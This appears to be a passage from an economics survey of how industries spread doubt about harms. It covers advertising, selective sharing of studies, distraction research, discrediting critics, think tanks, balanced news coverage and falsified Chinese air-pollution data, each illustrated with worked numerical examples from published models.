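Glaeser and Ujhelyi model misleading advertising for a product that harms its buyers, such as cigarettes. J identical companies sell the product, and buyers underestimate its harm to their health by an amount that depends on the companies' total spending on misleading advertising. For a given underestimate and a given total spend, each company's return on its next dollar of advertising is proportional to 1/(J + 1)², which is 1/4 for a monopolist and 1/25 for one of four competitors. The return is lower with more competitors because each company shares the benefit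 with its rivals and competition holds prices down. Total spending on misleading advertising therefore falls as the number of companies rises. Companies also spend less when the product is more harmful, because a given underestimate then raises their sales and prices by less.

A trade association can undo much of this. If the four competitors set their advertising together, they would count the gain to all of them, and their return on the next dollar would be 4/25, four times what each gets alone. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was such a joint body, which makes it more reasonable to treat the industry as a single buyer.

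Free-riding also disappears when a company can claim that its own brand is the safe one. Patent medicines were remedies that American companies sold with extravagant promises in the nineteenth century. The industry was highly competitive, yet companies advertised heavily because each was promoting its own product. The head of the industry's trade association said in 1900 that a third to a half of revenue went on advertising. In the 1950s, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission stopped cigarette companies from making health claims for particular brands. That rule protected smokers from false comparisons, but it also meant that health claims had to benefit the whole industry. According to the model, this should have weakened each company's reason to pay for them.

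### Taxing, banning or answering false claims

Glaeser and Ujhelyi compare the remedies open to a government, beginning with the case in which all advertising misleads.

| Remedy | Effect on misleading advertising | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or partial ban on misleading advertising | Brings it to the best attainable level | The government must recognise what is misleading |
| Tax on profits, with no deduction for advertising | Same as a tax on advertising | Also discourages honest advertising |
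| Tax on the product | Reduces it | Raises the price, which can leave buyers worse off |
| Price cap | Reduces it | Usually misses the best attainable level |
| Government counter-advertising | Can reduce or increase it | Companies may respond by advertising more |

Counter-advertising works poorly if it only cancels out what companies have said, because companies buy a new misleading advertisement to replace each one cancelled, and buyers end up as misinformed as before. The government does better if it reduces the share of people who misread advertising. Misleading advertising then reaches fewer people who will believe it, and companies also spend less on it.

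The ranking changes when advertising also gives buyers something they value. Companies that do less misleading advertising then also do less of the useful kind, so the government should tax misleading advertising less, and counter-advertising can also help. A tax on the product still adds nothing. Glaeser and Ujhelyi conclude that American cigarette policy, which restricted some advertising and countered the rest with health warnings, may have been efficient.

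They also show that some misinformation can raise welfare. A monopolist charges so much that people buy too little, so overrating the product can bring sales closer to the right level. They think this hardly matters for cigarettes, because the damage to health is so large. The argument doesn't justify the factory's conduct either, because its gas harms people who may never have bought anything from it.

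All these remedies work only if the government knows how harmful the product is. A populist government would not use them once the reassurance had worked, because it would share the citizens' mistaken belief. A tax on advertising would also not apply to a study that the company funded and a university scientist signed.

### When the industry has an opponent

Neither model includes an organised group opposing the industry. Yu (2005), in *Environmental Protection*, lets an industry group and an environmental group compete both by persuading the public and by lobbying the government. An earlier version, *Environmental Protection and Free Trade* (Yu, 2000), addresses why the United States passed 21 major federal environmental laws in the 1970s although environmental groups had little money for lobbying. In the model, a poor group has little influence if it can only make political contributions,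 but it always gains from educating the public. A group that is better at persuasion can still lose, because a shift in public opinion is worth more to the group with more influence as a lobbyist. In the 2005 article, campaigning and lobbying normally reinforce each other, but groups switch from one to the other when persuasion becomes more effective. Cheikbossian and Hafidi (2022), in *Lobbying, Public Persuasion, and Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition*, attribute this switching to one of Yu's assumptions about how the groups respond to each other's campaigns. In their model, which drops that assumption, campaigning and lobbying still reinforce each other when persuasion becomes more effective. The disagreement matters for what happens after an industry stops trying to reassure the public. Bramoullé and Orset leave lobbying out of their model but suspect that such an industry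 would lobby much harder, in which case the government might not adopt the strict rule when public opinion turns.

### Whether people take industry evidence for science

The main results of *Manufacturing Doubt* depend on the assumption that citizens give an industry's study the same weight as an independent one. Bramoullé and Orset support this assumption by pointing to hidden funding and to news reports that give the industry and the scientists equal space, a practice the economist Jesse Shapiro has modelled.

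Companies have tried to hide their role in producing evidence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) describes a covert effort by Philip Morris International to find European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco companies who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that people may see a company's own research as less legitimate than independent work. Both observations suggest that audiences are suspicious of evidence they can trace to a company. Hiding the source would waste money if everyone were as naive as the model's citizens. The assumption that citizens are naive is therefore most plausible when the funding is secret, and much less plausible when the report names the company.

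Partial scepticism among citizens can be enough to make reassurance unprofitable for the industry. Suppose they know which studies come from the industry and count each as some fraction of an independent one. For the industry, this has the same effect as a higher price for evidence. In the example, a piece of evidence costs 5, and the industry would never campaign at a price of 8 or more. It would therefore buy none if citizens counted its studies at less than about 63 percent of full weight, whatever scientists believed. If a piece cost 1, this threshold would fall to about 13 percent. A rule that makes authors disclose their funding may thus be enough to stop expensive studies, but cheap ones would remain profitable unless citizens dismissed them almost completely.

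Disclosure must also be reliable. If the factory's neighbours know that the company secretly pays for studies but can't tell which ones, they may discount reassuring studies in general. Suppose honest studies imply a 50 percent chance of harm, but the neighbours ignore two reassuring ones because they expect the company to have bought two. If it has bought none, they will estimate the chance at 77 percent. The company then has a reason to buy two studies just to bring their estimate back to the correct 50 percent. That wastes its money, and an honest scientist who finds that the gas is harmless still has trouble persuading anyone.

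If the funding is visible and readers are fully sceptical, the company's studies change nothing, and it has no reason to pay for them. It may then turn to other organisations. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) studies companies that create a think tank to oppose campaigners, and finds that the think tank cannot always persuade as well as the best-designed study in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense. Reassuring citizens is also pointless under a technocratic government, which ignores their beliefs, so the company would have to influence the scientists' evidence instead. It may not need to fake anything. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows that an industry can mislead even policy makers who update rationally on all the evidence they have, by promoting favourable independent research and publishing its own results selectively.

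## Selecting true evidence and discrediting critics

An industry doesn't have to pay for studies if independent scientists have already published some that suit it. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent doctors, journalists and policy makers almost 200,000 copies of a pamphlet called *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. It emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues call this tactic selective sharing, and they built a simulation to find out how badly it can mislead people when every study is genuine.

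### Sharing only the convenient studies

In the simulation, scientists compare a familiar action that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, but they don't know at first whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, the scientists who favour the new action try it a fixed number of times and share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests. They start out doubting the new action and update on the results of the scientists they follow and on whatever a propagandist sends them. The propagandist sees every scientist's results but passes on only those in which the new action did badly.

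Weatherall and colleagues call the policy makers rational because they apply Bayes' rule to all the evidence they receive. But the policy makers don't allow for how the propagandist chose that evidence, so they are naive in the same sense as the factory's naive neighbours.

The factory example shows why small studies help a propagandist. Suppose the gas is harmful, and each observation of a resident has a 55 percent chance of pointing to harm. If the gas were harmless, the chance would be 45 percent. An observation that points to harm then exactly cancels one that points away from it, so only the difference between their numbers matters. On average, 1,000 observations include 100 more that point to harm than away from it. The amount of contrary evidence the company can extract from them depends on how scientists divide them into studies.

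| How scientists divide 1,000 observations | Studies that point away from harm | Surplus against harm in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 100 studies of 10 | 26 | 79 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

An official who reads all hundred studies of ten, and also the 26 that the company sends, sees a surplus of 100 − 79 = 21 in favour of harm. An official who reads only half of the hundred, along with the company's 26, sees 50 − 79 = −29, a surplus of 29 against harm. Starting from even odds, the second official becomes more than 99 percent sure that the gas is harmless, although no scientist has made an error and nobody has lied.

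Part of this effect comes from counting the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the company. If the official who reads half the studies ignores duplicates, the company's surplus shrinks to about 40, and the evidence points slightly towards harm. An official who reads only a quarter is still misled. When Weatherall and colleagues removed double counting from their simulation, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who followed many scientists, but the results were otherwise similar.

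In simulations with 20 scientists who each ran ten tests per round, and a new action that worked 55 percent of the time, policy makers ended up favouring the worse action even though the scientists had settled on the better one. Policy makers were misled less when they followed more scientists. The propagandist was also less effective when the new action was much better than the old one, because fewer studies then favoured the old action by chance.

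Adding more scientists can make matters worse. If policy makers follow a fixed number of scientists, the extra ones mostly supply the propagandist with more studies that reached the wrong conclusion by chance. A long scientific debate can also take policy makers further from the truth with each round, if the propagandist shifts their beliefs more per round than the scientists do.

Weatherall and colleagues also simulate a propagandist who runs experiments honestly but publishes only the convenient results. This propagandist should make each study as small as possible, for the reason the table shows. But selective sharing is often the better tactic, because it costs less and people may ignore research that a company funded itself.

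A company can also fund scientists whose methods already tend to give the answers it wants. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection. In one of their cases, researchers tested heart drugs by measuring whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and the drugs did well. Later, studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. Industry had funded the first kind of study and not the second. The funding let scientists who measured heartbeats publish more than others, without anyone having to change their methods or views.

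This does not prove that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation. Regulation could also have been delayed because smoking was part of everyday life, including among doctors and legislators, and because the industry gave politicians a lot of money. Weatherall and colleagues argue that the simulation and the historical record together make a strong case that the tactic mattered. Their argument seems reasonable for the pamphlet, which went to busy people who were unlikely to read the whole literature.

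The most reliable defence is to give the propagandist fewer results to choose from. Funders can pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and scientists can pool small studies before publishing. Policy makers can listen to more scientists, or check whether one source's results differ too much from the rest. General distrust is riskier. Earlier work by O'Connor and Weatherall found that some seemingly sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

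### Pointing to other causes

Larger studies don't help if the company shares good research on a different question. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were true and important, and they were useful to cigarette companies because they gave people another explanation for the disease.

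O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain how such research can change what a careful reader believes about the industry's own product. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity. In their model, a population may drink a lot of sugary drinks, and it may be largely sedentary. A reader thinks each is 80 percent likely, and that neither affects the other. The reader also has a view of how likely obesity is to rise in each case:

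| Population | Chance that obesity rises, before | Chance that obesity rises, after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 10% | 10% |
| Sugary drinks only | 80% | 50% |
| Sedentary only | 80% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 95% |

Weighting the "before" column by how likely each case is gives an overall chance of 83.6 percent that obesity rises. The reader then learns that a sedentary life is a stronger cause than they thought, which raises the last two rows to 90 and 95 percent. The new research doesn't change their view of how common each habit is, or of how likely obesity is to rise overall, so the weighted average must still be 83.6 percent. The only other number that can change is the one for sugary drinks alone, which has to fall to 50 percent. This is called *explaining away*, where the better one cause accounts for an outcome, the less the reader needs the other to explain it.

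The shift also weakens the case for a rule. Before the new research, the reader would expect giving up sugary drinks to lower a population's chance of rising obesity from 88 to 66 percent, a reduction of 22 percentage points. Afterwards, the reader would expect a reduction of 12 points. Someone who thought a 22-point reduction justified a tax on sugary drinks might not think a 12-point reduction does, even though nothing they read was false or about sugary drinks.

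The result depends on what the reader holds fixed. If the research on exercise also persuaded them that obesity was more likely to rise overall, their estimate for sugary drinks wouldn't have to fall as far. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the model needs assumptions about what stays fixed to give a definite answer. The model also doesn't show that the new estimate is less accurate than the old one. If the reader had overestimated the effect of sugary drinks, the company would have corrected them. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that companies choose causes that currently get little attention and supply far more information about those causes than about their own products. This is plausible, but it means the harm comes from the imbalance in what people hear, which the model doesn't measure.

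Companies can also distract people with a rule's side effects. For example, US politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for whale deaths. Scientists study that risk, but the politicians leave out the larger benefits of replacing fossil fuels. In O'Connor and Freeborn's illustration, the good and bad outcomes of wind power count equally. If the chance of the good outcome stays at 80 percent and the perceived chance of the bad one rises from 50 to 90 percent, the policy's expected value falls from 0.3 to −0.1.

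Explaining away works because readers infer the effect of sugary drinks from what exercise does not explain. It would stop working if they had direct evidence, such as a trial that changed what people drank but not how much they exercised. O'Connor and Freeborn propose that a public body should collect industry money and decide which research it supports, so that no company could fund research on only one of the causes. The industry would try to influence that body too. O'Connor and Freeborn also suggest that a company that publicises research on exercise should have to mention the evidence on soda and diabetes.

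### Casting doubt on the messenger

In 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist who chaired a think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, and had consulted for the tobacco industry. Seitz accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of altering a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to "deceive policy makers and the public". The charge was false. Santer had edited his chapter in response to comments from other scientists. He and 40 colleagues wrote a rebuttal, but the newspaper cut it heavily and removed the colleagues' names, so Santer appeared to be defending himself alone.

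An accusation of this kind can make people less worried about a harm even if it contains no information about the harm. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon analyse the tactic with Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this theory with a prosecutor who gets more convictions from a judge by designing the investigation to his advantage. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's analysis, the company designs an investigation into its critics.

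In their model, a campaign group knows whether a harm is mild or severe, but the government does not. A *moderate* group wants a slightly stricter rule than the government does and campaigns only if the harm is severe, because campaigning costs money. A *radical* group campaigns either way. The government wants the strictness of a rule to match the severity of the harm, but making any rule takes a fixed amount of staff time, consultation and legal procedure.

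Suppose a mild harm has a severity of 1, a severe harm has a severity of 3, and the chance that the harm is severe is 25 percent. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the severity and the strictness of the rule, so its loss without a rule is 1 if the harm is mild and 9 if it is severe. Making a rule adds 4 to the loss. The government would therefore regulate a harm it knew to be severe and ignore one it knew to be mild. If it is unsure, it regulates only if it thinks the harm is more likely to be severe than mild.

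The government starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the group is radical. When the group campaigns, the government's estimate that the harm is severe becomes:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 77%

The government then makes a rule with a strictness of about 2.5. If it thought the chance of a radical group was one in three, the same calculation would give 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × ⅓), or 50 percent, and it would not make a rule. To prevent the rule, the company therefore needs to raise the government's estimate of that chance from 10 to 33 percent.

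It can't do so every time, because the suspicion of a government that understands the investigation will still average 10 percent. But it can commission an investigation that always labels a radical group "radical" and gives a moderate group the same label two times in nine. The investigation then reports "radical" 30 percent of the time, and a third of those reports are correct. In the other 70 percent of cases, it clears the group completely. The government's average suspicion is still 10 percent (0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 0).

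Before the investigation, the government regulated every severe harm. Now it leaves 30 percent of them unregulated. When the investigation clears the group, however, the company faces a stricter rule, 3 instead of 2.5, because the government then trusts the group fully. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon assume that a rule's burden on the company rises with the square of its strictness, so the investigation reduces the average burden from 2.09 to 1.58, about a quarter.

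The fixed cost makes this possible because it creates a threshold below which the government does nothing, and the company can aim for that threshold. In this example, the company gains from spreading doubt only if the cost is between 2.25 and about 6.4. Below that range, the government would regulate without hearing from anyone, and above it, the government wouldn't act even if the group campaigned.

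Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon also prove that the investigation leaves the government better off, because the government makes fewer rules and so saves effort. In the example, the government's average loss, which combines this effort with the damage from missing or badly fitting rules, falls from 2.21 to 2.13. But the damage alone rises from 0.91 to 1.43. Officials who do the work of regulating may therefore have little reason to object to a campaign that leaves the public less protected.

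The attack on Santer only partly fits this model. The company in the model commits to publishing the result even if it clears the group, but nobody expected Seitz's article to clear Santer, so a fully sceptical government would have ignored it. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon observe that the argument was too complicated for most people to follow and could look like an ordinary dispute between two sides, which suggests that it persuaded people who weren't reading sceptically.

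A group can protect itself by building a record of staying quiet about mild harms. If the government's initial suspicion were 1 percent instead of 10, the investigation could label the group radical only 3 percent of the time. A government could also make regulation cheaper, for instance by giving an existing agency standing powers, or measure the harm directly instead of relying on the group's claims.

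### Founding a rival think tank

A company that commissions an investigation will be tempted to bury a result that clears its critics. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon suggest that it could instead found a think tank, whose staff changes slowly and so commits it to a certain mix of views. The think tank knows how severe the harm is. A moderate think tank argues against a rule only when the harm is mild, while a radical one always does. When the think tank and a campaign group both speak up, the government has to guess which is exaggerating.

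The think tank cannot help the company if everyone knows it is radical, because the government would ignore it. It has to be honest often enough for the government to listen. With the numbers above, the company does best when the think tank has a 30 percent chance of being radical. Both organisations then speak up equally often whether the harm is mild or severe, so the government is only 50 percent sure that it is severe and does nothing. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has the kind of mixture the model describes. One of its economists has written in favour of carbon taxes, while another fellow has accused climate activists of following a "secular religion".

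In this example, the think tank serves the company exactly as well as the best investigation would. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon find that the think tank does worse than the best investigation when a severe harm is more than twice as bad as a mild one and making a rule costs less than a quarter of the loss from leaving a severe harm unregulated. For example, suppose a severe harm has a severity of 5 and a probability of 10 percent, and everything else stays the same.

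| Company's tactic | Average burden, severe harm = 3 | Average burden, severe harm = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 | 1.83 |
| Think tank | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Best investigation | 1.58 | 1.68 |

In the second case, the think tank achieves only about half the possible gain. When a moderate think tank stays silent, the government becomes certain the harm is severe and sets a rule of 5. The best investigation leaves a little suspicion even when it clears the group, which keeps the rule at 4. If the government's initial suspicion of the group were 5 percent instead of 10, founding a think tank would leave the company worse off than doing nothing, but an investigation would still help it slightly.

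The Marshall Institute had used this tactic on climate change before the attack on Santer. In 1989 it issued a paper that attributed any warming to the sun. No climate scientist wrote it and nobody peer-reviewed it, but the institute presented it to senior White House staff. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway conclude that the paper stopped the administration's progress towards a climate policy.

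Peer review would have exposed that paper's weakness, if White House staff had asked for it. The model also assumes that a reputation belongs to the think tank as a whole, so officials could weaken the tactic by judging each author on their own record. Exposing the funding has a more limited effect. ExxonMobil gave think tanks more than $20 million to spread doubt about global warming, and after Greenpeace publicised this, the company stopped paying the largest recipient, the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 2007 it still gave more than $2 million to others. Other potential recipients included the trade associations, foundations, advocacy groups and public relations firms that *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) lists alongside think tanks in the organised opposition to climate action.

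## How news coverage passes distortion on

Few people read an industry's pamphlets or a think tank's papers, but many read news stories that draw on them. In 1998 a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan to recruit and train five scientists to work with the media. The plan also called for trained scientists to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets, and one of its measures of success was the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) explains why journalists who know that the evidence favours one side may still report both.

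### Why a reporter gives both sides

Shapiro's model has a voter, a journalist and two interest groups with opposite aims. Suppose the factory town thinks the gas is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and gets its news from a reporter who knows the research. The research has an 80% chance of pointing clearly to the right answer. Otherwise it is mixed and uninformative. The town sets its rule, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 1 (the strictest), equal to its estimate of the chance of harm.

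The company and an environmental group can each buy a claim that contradicts clear research, and the town can't tell such a claim from a real finding. A claim costs 20 percent of what the buyer would gain if the rule moved from one end of the scale to the other.

The town also doesn't know what kind of reporter it has. One reporter in ten is captured, meaning she always takes the side she sympathises with, whatever the research shows. Captured reporters are equally likely to favour the company or the environmentalists. Another one in ten always reports exactly what the research shows. The other eight are ordinary reporters, who want readers to trust and pay them when the next issue comes up. The interest groups know which kind they are dealing with, and buy claims only for ordinary reporters because the others would ignore the claims.

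Suppose the research clearly shows harm, the company has bought a claim of safety, and an ordinary reporter covers the story. If she reports only the harm, readers may suspect that the environmental group has captured her, because a reporter captured by that group would have written the same article. They would put the chance of this at 38 percent, even after the harm has become obvious to everyone. If she reports both sides, the chance falls to zero, because captured reporters never do that. So she reports both. She needs the company's claim to do this, because she doesn't make up evidence.

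The town understands all of this but still can't work out the truth, because a two-sided article might mean that the research is mixed, that the company has answered clear evidence of harm, or that the environmental group has answered clear evidence of safety. The town's estimate therefore stays at 50 percent. An article that reported only the harm would have raised it to 72 percent, so the company's claim lowers the rule by 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 needed for the claim to be worthwhile for the company.

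In this example, 82 percent of articles give both sides. The town's average loss, measured as the squared gap between the rule it chooses and the right one, is 0.24. It would be 0.25 with no news and 0.09 if ordinary reporters simply reported the research. Shapiro proves that if nearly all reporters are ordinary, the voter learns nothing whenever a claim costs less than half of what moving the rule across its full range is worth to the buyer. The threshold is half because a two-sided article moves the rule halfway, from one end of the scale to the middle.

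These readers are fully sceptical, unlike the citizens in *Manufacturing Doubt*, who mistake the industry's evidence for science. They learn nothing because the reporter fears for her reputation and the interest groups can exploit that fear. She would report only the research if she had no such fear or if the groups made no claims.

The company also benefits from having an opponent that could buy claims too. If the town knew that only companies bought claims, and that the research was almost always clear, it would take a two-sided article as a sign of harm. Shapiro argues that both sides contest scientific evidence in practice, citing Greenpeace's campaign against genetically modified foods.

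A reporter might try to signal the truth by describing the other side more precisely. In 1998 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that 1997 had been the warmest year of the century, and added in a subheading that some people remained sceptical. It did not identify the sceptics as an organisation of mostly retired academics until the eighth paragraph. Shapiro points out that a subheading about "retired scientists" would have told readers more, but a newspaper with an environmentalist agenda would have written the same thing.

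### Clearer evidence, wider gap

In the model, better science can widen the gap between the rule people choose and the one they would choose if ordinary reporters reported only the research, although one might expect it to make such campaigns harder. Suppose a claim costs 35 percent of the full range instead of 20, so that groups don't always buy one.

| Chance that the research is clear | How often the side it contradicts buys a claim | Average loss if ordinary reporters report only the research | Actual average loss | Gap |
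|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

When the research is more likely to be clear, readers have more reason to believe a one-sided article, so the group that the article would hurt gains more by preventing it. Groups therefore buy more claims, and a larger share of the remaining one-sided articles comes from captured reporters. This continues until readers trust one-sided articles no more than before. In all three rows, a third of articles take one side, and readers think those articles are 85 percent likely to be right.

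The better science leaves the town in the bottom row no better or worse off than the town in the top row. The result would weaken if claims cost more to produce when the evidence was clearer. Shapiro doubts that the cost rises enough to matter, because climate sceptics managed to dispute even the trend in global temperatures.

### Climate news and public opinion

Shapiro cites a count in which 69 percent of US television news items on human-caused warming from 1995 to 2004 gave roughly equal attention to competing views, although the scientific consensus had by then been clear for years. Most journalists do not seem to have doubted the consensus themselves. In a survey of climate journalists in five countries, only 14 percent thought that sceptics had important alternative viewpoints, but more than a third thought that sceptics should get equal treatment.

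If people learn little from such coverage, those who follow the news should know no more about warming than those who don't. In a 2006 survey, 71 percent of Americans who read a newspaper daily said there was solid evidence that the earth was warming, compared with 68 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In a 2008 survey, by contrast, 61 percent of regular newspaper readers knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, compared with 43 percent of other people. The gap on warming was also small within each political group (Democrats, Republicans and independents). But each group had about 500 people or fewer, so the survey could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

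Countries differ in the way the model predicts:

| | Germany | Italy | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who think rising temperatures have a human cause (2010) | 60% | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| Newspaper articles that mention sceptical scientists (2000–2010) | 2% | no data | 17% | 24% |
| Journalists who define objectivity as fairly expressing each side's position (1990–1992) | 21% | 28% | 31% | 40% |

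Newspapers might quote more sceptics because their readers are already sceptical, which would reverse cause and effect. The last row makes this less likely, because it describes a general habit of journalists that probably predates the climate debate. Still, four countries are a very small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

Shapiro also compares climate change with the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans. Companies had less to lose from a ban on CFCs, because substitutes already existed for many uses. CFC producers campaigned at first, but scientists and officials dominated the debate in the 1970s, and the United States banned non-essential uses. The comparison counts against the idea that Americans simply dislike environmental rules. It doesn't isolate the role of the media, though, because a cheaper rule is easier to pass regardless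 of news coverage.

The best evidence that balanced articles create doubt comes from a different controversy, over the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In a laboratory experiment that Shapiro cites, people who read a balanced article about the claim became less certain about it and more likely to think that experts disagreed. Thousands of US families sought compensation for harm they blamed on the vaccine, but many of the activists who spread the claim seem to have been motivated more by conviction than by money. This kind of distortion therefore doesn't always require an informed industry.

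Shapiro calls his evidence "only suggestive". He also thinks the model goes too far, because it often predicts that voters learn nothing. He expects Americans to accept human-caused warming eventually, as they accepted that smoking causes cancer. The *New York Times* routinely quoted the tobacco industry on smoking and cancer until 1979, and then stopped. The model can't explain such a change, because it doesn't follow beliefs about one issue over time.

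### An outlet that leans towards regulation

In *Competing for the Public Through the News Media*, Baron (2005) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about who distorts the news. In his model, an industry and an activist each have evidence about an externality and can give it to a news outlet or conceal it. The outlet can also investigate on its own. Citizens decide whether to buy the industry's product and whether to regulate it, and without the outlet they would choose not to regulate.

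The outlet slants its reports towards regulation because of its role in society. The slant does some good by leading people to buy less of a harmful product and shifting votes towards a rule. But it also affects what the outlet's sources tell it. The activist conceals evidence that the harm is small, while the industry reveals everything it knows. This is probably because the outlet gives the activist the benefit of the doubt but would hold silence against the industry, as in unravelling.

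Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the models. Baron's sources can hide evidence but can't invent it, whereas Shapiro's interest groups can buy claims that pass for facts. Baron's outlet also has a reason to favour regulation, whereas Shapiro's reporter wants to appear neutral. Baron's model fits better if anyone can check the factory's measurements and the local newspaper distrusts the company, and Shapiro's fits better if the dispute is about research that readers can't judge. The oil industry's 1998 plan looks much more like Shapiro's model, since it aimed to supply journalists with doubts.

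*Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) models rival interests that secretly take over individual news items and can then print whatever they like. This makes strong messages more common, instead of producing two-sided ones as in Shapiro's model. Readers respond by discounting strong messages most heavily, although those would be the most informative if honest. The two sides' efforts therefore leave readers knowing less instead of cancelling out.

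### Advertisers and recall news

A company may be able to influence a newspaper's coverage without supplying a claim if the newspaper depends on its advertising. This influence is hard to measure because newspapers that carry more of a company's advertisements may also have readers with different interests. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, addressed this problem by studying how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Carmakers want little coverage of their recalls, even though readers want to know about the danger.

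Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. Readers' interests can't easily explain this, because a carmaker would probably advertise most where many people drive or might buy its cars, and those readers should want more news about its recalls. Recalls are also a demanding test of advertising's influence, because they are already public and a newspaper can report them without any investigation. A newspaper could much more easily ignore the factory's gas, which would take time and money to discover. But the result doesn't show that advertising changes what readers believe, because they may hear about a recall from the carmaker or another newspaper.

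### Disclosure, fairness rules and competition

Shapiro's main remedy is for journalists to disclose their political leanings. Suppose everyone in the town knows that the reporter sympathises with the company. If the research clearly shows harm, she can report only the harm without raising suspicion, because a reporter captured by the company would never do so. The company then gains nothing by buying a claim. With claims at 20 percent of the full range, as in the first example, the town would hear about clear evidence of harm nine times in ten and would be certain it was true. The town's average loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.10. She would be less useful when the research showed the gas was safe, because she would still give both sides whenever the environmental group bought a claim.

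Many news organisations forbid this kind of disclosure. The *New York Times* tells staff not to wear campaign buttons and warns them that readers may misinterpret even a bumper sticker on the family car. Shapiro suggests people may see a journalist who declares a preference as more likely to be captured than one who keeps quiet. If people are right, the journalists who disclose would be the least trustworthy, and the benefit of disclosure would be smaller than in the example.

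Rules that require broadcasters to present all sides can leave voters less informed. The United States enforced such a rule, the Fairness Doctrine, until 1987. In Shapiro's model, if claims cost less than half of the full range, both groups buy them and the rule forces even the most honest reporter to include them, so the voter learns nothing. If claims cost more, neither group buys them, and the rule helps by making captured reporters include facts they would have left out. In 2010, partly because of criticism of its climate coverage, the British Broadcasting Corporation clarified in its guidelines that minority views need not get the same weight as the consensus.

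Competition between outlets can correct some distortions in the news but not others. In Shapiro's model it changes nothing, because every reporter has the same fear and writes the same two-sided article. In *Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004), slant comes from journalists' career interests and also survives competition. Anderson and McLaren (2010) study outlets that withhold news from readers who know the owners' biases but not how much the outlets have found out. The same doubt lets a company hide a bad measurement. Competition can prevent outlets from withholding news this way, but owners may remove that competition by merging their outlets.

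Readers can also protect themselves by choosing where they get their news. Alonso and Padró i Miquel find that rational readers tend to choose outlets that lean their way. Someone who already thinks the gas is harmless would change their mind only after a believable report of harm, and they would find that report more believable in a newspaper that usually sides with the company.

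## Whether information about harm changes support for regulation

The models assume both that information changes what people believe about a harm and that people who think the harm is smaller want a weaker rule. If the second assumption is wrong, an industry gains little from persuading people that the harm is small. Researchers have measured the first effect far better than the second, and some of the best measurements come from Chinese cities that reported cleaner air than they had.

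### Falsified air readings

China has published a daily air pollution index for major cities since 2000. Local governments supplied the readings, and the central government used the index to judge their performance. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the resulting incentive in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed at least 80 percent blue sky days to qualify for a national award, and the requirement rose to 85 percent in 2007.

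A target like this can leave a trace in the data. Air that measures 101 is hardly different from air that measures 99, so over several years an honest city should report about as many days just above the cut-off of 100 as just below it. If a city reports 40 days between 98 and 100 but only five between 101 and 103, someone has probably reported some days as cleaner than they were. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) looked for such gaps in daily data from 2001 to 2010 and found them in about half of the cities' reports of PM10, the particles small enough to inhale. Suspicious reports were most common on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect.

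The test detects only cities that altered readings near the cut-off. It would miss a city that lowered every reading by a fifth, because that would leave no gap at the cut-off. It also doesn't measure how much dirtier the air was than reported.

Greenstone, He and colleagues could measure the understatement more directly, because China later installed automatic monitors that local officials found much harder to manipulate. The monitors started on different dates across 654 stations in 123 cities, and the researchers compared reported pollution just before and just after each date. Switching on a monitor does not change the air, so a sudden rise in the readings shows that the earlier ones were too low. Reported pollution did rise, while satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution. More polluted cities were more likely to have underreported, and richer cities were less likely.

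Automating air-quality monitoring made cheating harder but didn't end it. In late 2016 the authorities arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for, among other things, stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

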